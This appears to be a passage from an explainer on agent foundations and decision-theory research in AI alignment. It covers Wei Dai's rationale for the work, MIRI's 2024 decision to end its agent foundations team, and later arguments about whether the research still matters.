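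This argument for the research depends on rejecting one kind of realism, the view that all reasoners approach the same perfect rationality as they become more intelligent. If that view were true, an AI's initial decision theory would matter much less. In a later discussion of the same exchange, one commenter said that decision theory is probably more like values than like beliefs about the world, so intelligent agents needn't agree on it. Another expected considerable convergence, but only within certain classes of starting point, as happens with Bayesian priors. Neither view implies that an AI will end up with a decision theory its makers would approve of.

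### Wei Dai's reasons

Dai also worried about AI systems with flawed decision theories, but had little hope that people would find a definitive solution before building superintelligence. In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, Dai explained why the work was still interesting. It could help people understand how a flawed decision procedure might make an AI fail, help them make progress on puzzles such as free will and anthropic reasoning, and provide evidence about the nature of rationality, including whether realism about rationality is true. People could therefore do the research without first accepting realism.

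Dai thought an AI would have to be able to find and fix flaws in its own decision theory. A reader asked how people could trust the AI to do this if they couldn't first check that the theory had no flaws. Dai answered that nobody could check this definitively, because nobody has a formal definition of a flaw, and a proposed definition might itself be flawed. Dai thought it would be easier to work out how to do philosophy well and give the AI that ability, just as someone factoring a very large number does better to look for an algorithm than to start dividing.

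Dai also guessed that people who start with a roughly right philosophical method might be able to correct their mistakes and end up with the right one, but that they didn't seem to have a decision theory close enough to the correct one to improve in this way. In 2012, Yudkowsky had taken nearly the opposite view, arguing that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure would produce the right answer, so the makers of an AI can't be confident that it is running such a procedure.

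Dai's plan replaces one unsolved problem with another, since nobody has a precise account of good philosophy either. Still, Dai thought decision theory was more tractable than most philosophy because a proposal has to solve many problems at once, which makes progress easier to recognise. But Dai acknowledged that the lack of clear progress in recent years could count against this view.

### Why MIRI ended the programme

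MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013, but its *April 2024 Newsletter* announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy. MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic about humanity solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. Its *May 2024 Newsletter* added that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected, and had made them more pessimistic.

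MIRI (2024) announced in June that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the decision, and then on applying for grants and looking for jobs.

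MIRI's reasons were about time and tractability. Someone could accept all of them and still believe that researchers could eventually find a simple theory of rationality or a uniquely correct decision theory. Progress in language models bears more directly on Shah's third claim, since companies were building impressive systems while the theory was still incomplete. Demski had allowed for this in 2020, when he said it might be quite possible to make AI more capable "blindly", mostly by using more computing power.

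One reader of MIRI's June newsletter thought the decision was inconsistent with the new strategy. The point of a pause is to use the extra time, so the reader asked why MIRI wouldn't keep sponsoring research into problems it believed people would have to solve. MIRI said only that parting ways "made the most sense". The objection is fair, because a slow research programme is worth more if a long pause is likely. MIRI could answer that it had limited money and staff, and that there would be no extra time unless the campaign for a pause succeeded.

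When Roko, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked in December 2024 what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team said that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" for its time and said that many of the team's ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

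### The work after MIRI

The research now depends on people outside the organisation that started it. Ngo, once the research's best-known sceptic, now endorses something close to the realism he criticised. In 2025 Alex Altair defended the field, describing it as neither really mathematics nor really science. The anonymous critic who wanted the field's theories tested on existing agents could have done so while accepting that a correct theory exists.

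Kosoy had offered a different justification for working on the theory in the discussion of Rice's post. Kosoy wrote that a sane civilisation would not build AGI until it could carry out Plan A, the plan with the strongest guarantees. In the real world, Kosoy argued, researchers should use the best plan that is ready by the time competing projects become too dangerous to ignore. That is a reason to keep working on the theory even if the full version will probably come too late, because a partial one might still support a weaker plan.

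Others think decision theory is already useful for forecasting. In the later discussion of Yudkowsky's exchange with Cohen, one participant said that questions about decision theory came up in nearly every conversation about AI safety or strategy, for example when people tried to predict whether many copies of an AI would cooperate. The participant compared having no agreed answer to having to manage without probability theory. Another replied that such predictions require only facts about how agents with a given decision theory behave, not a better theory. The first participant wasn't planning to work on the problem either, because a quick breakthrough seemed unlikely, but thought it would have been worth investing quite a bit in MIRI's position fifteen years earlier, in case the problem turned out to be easy.
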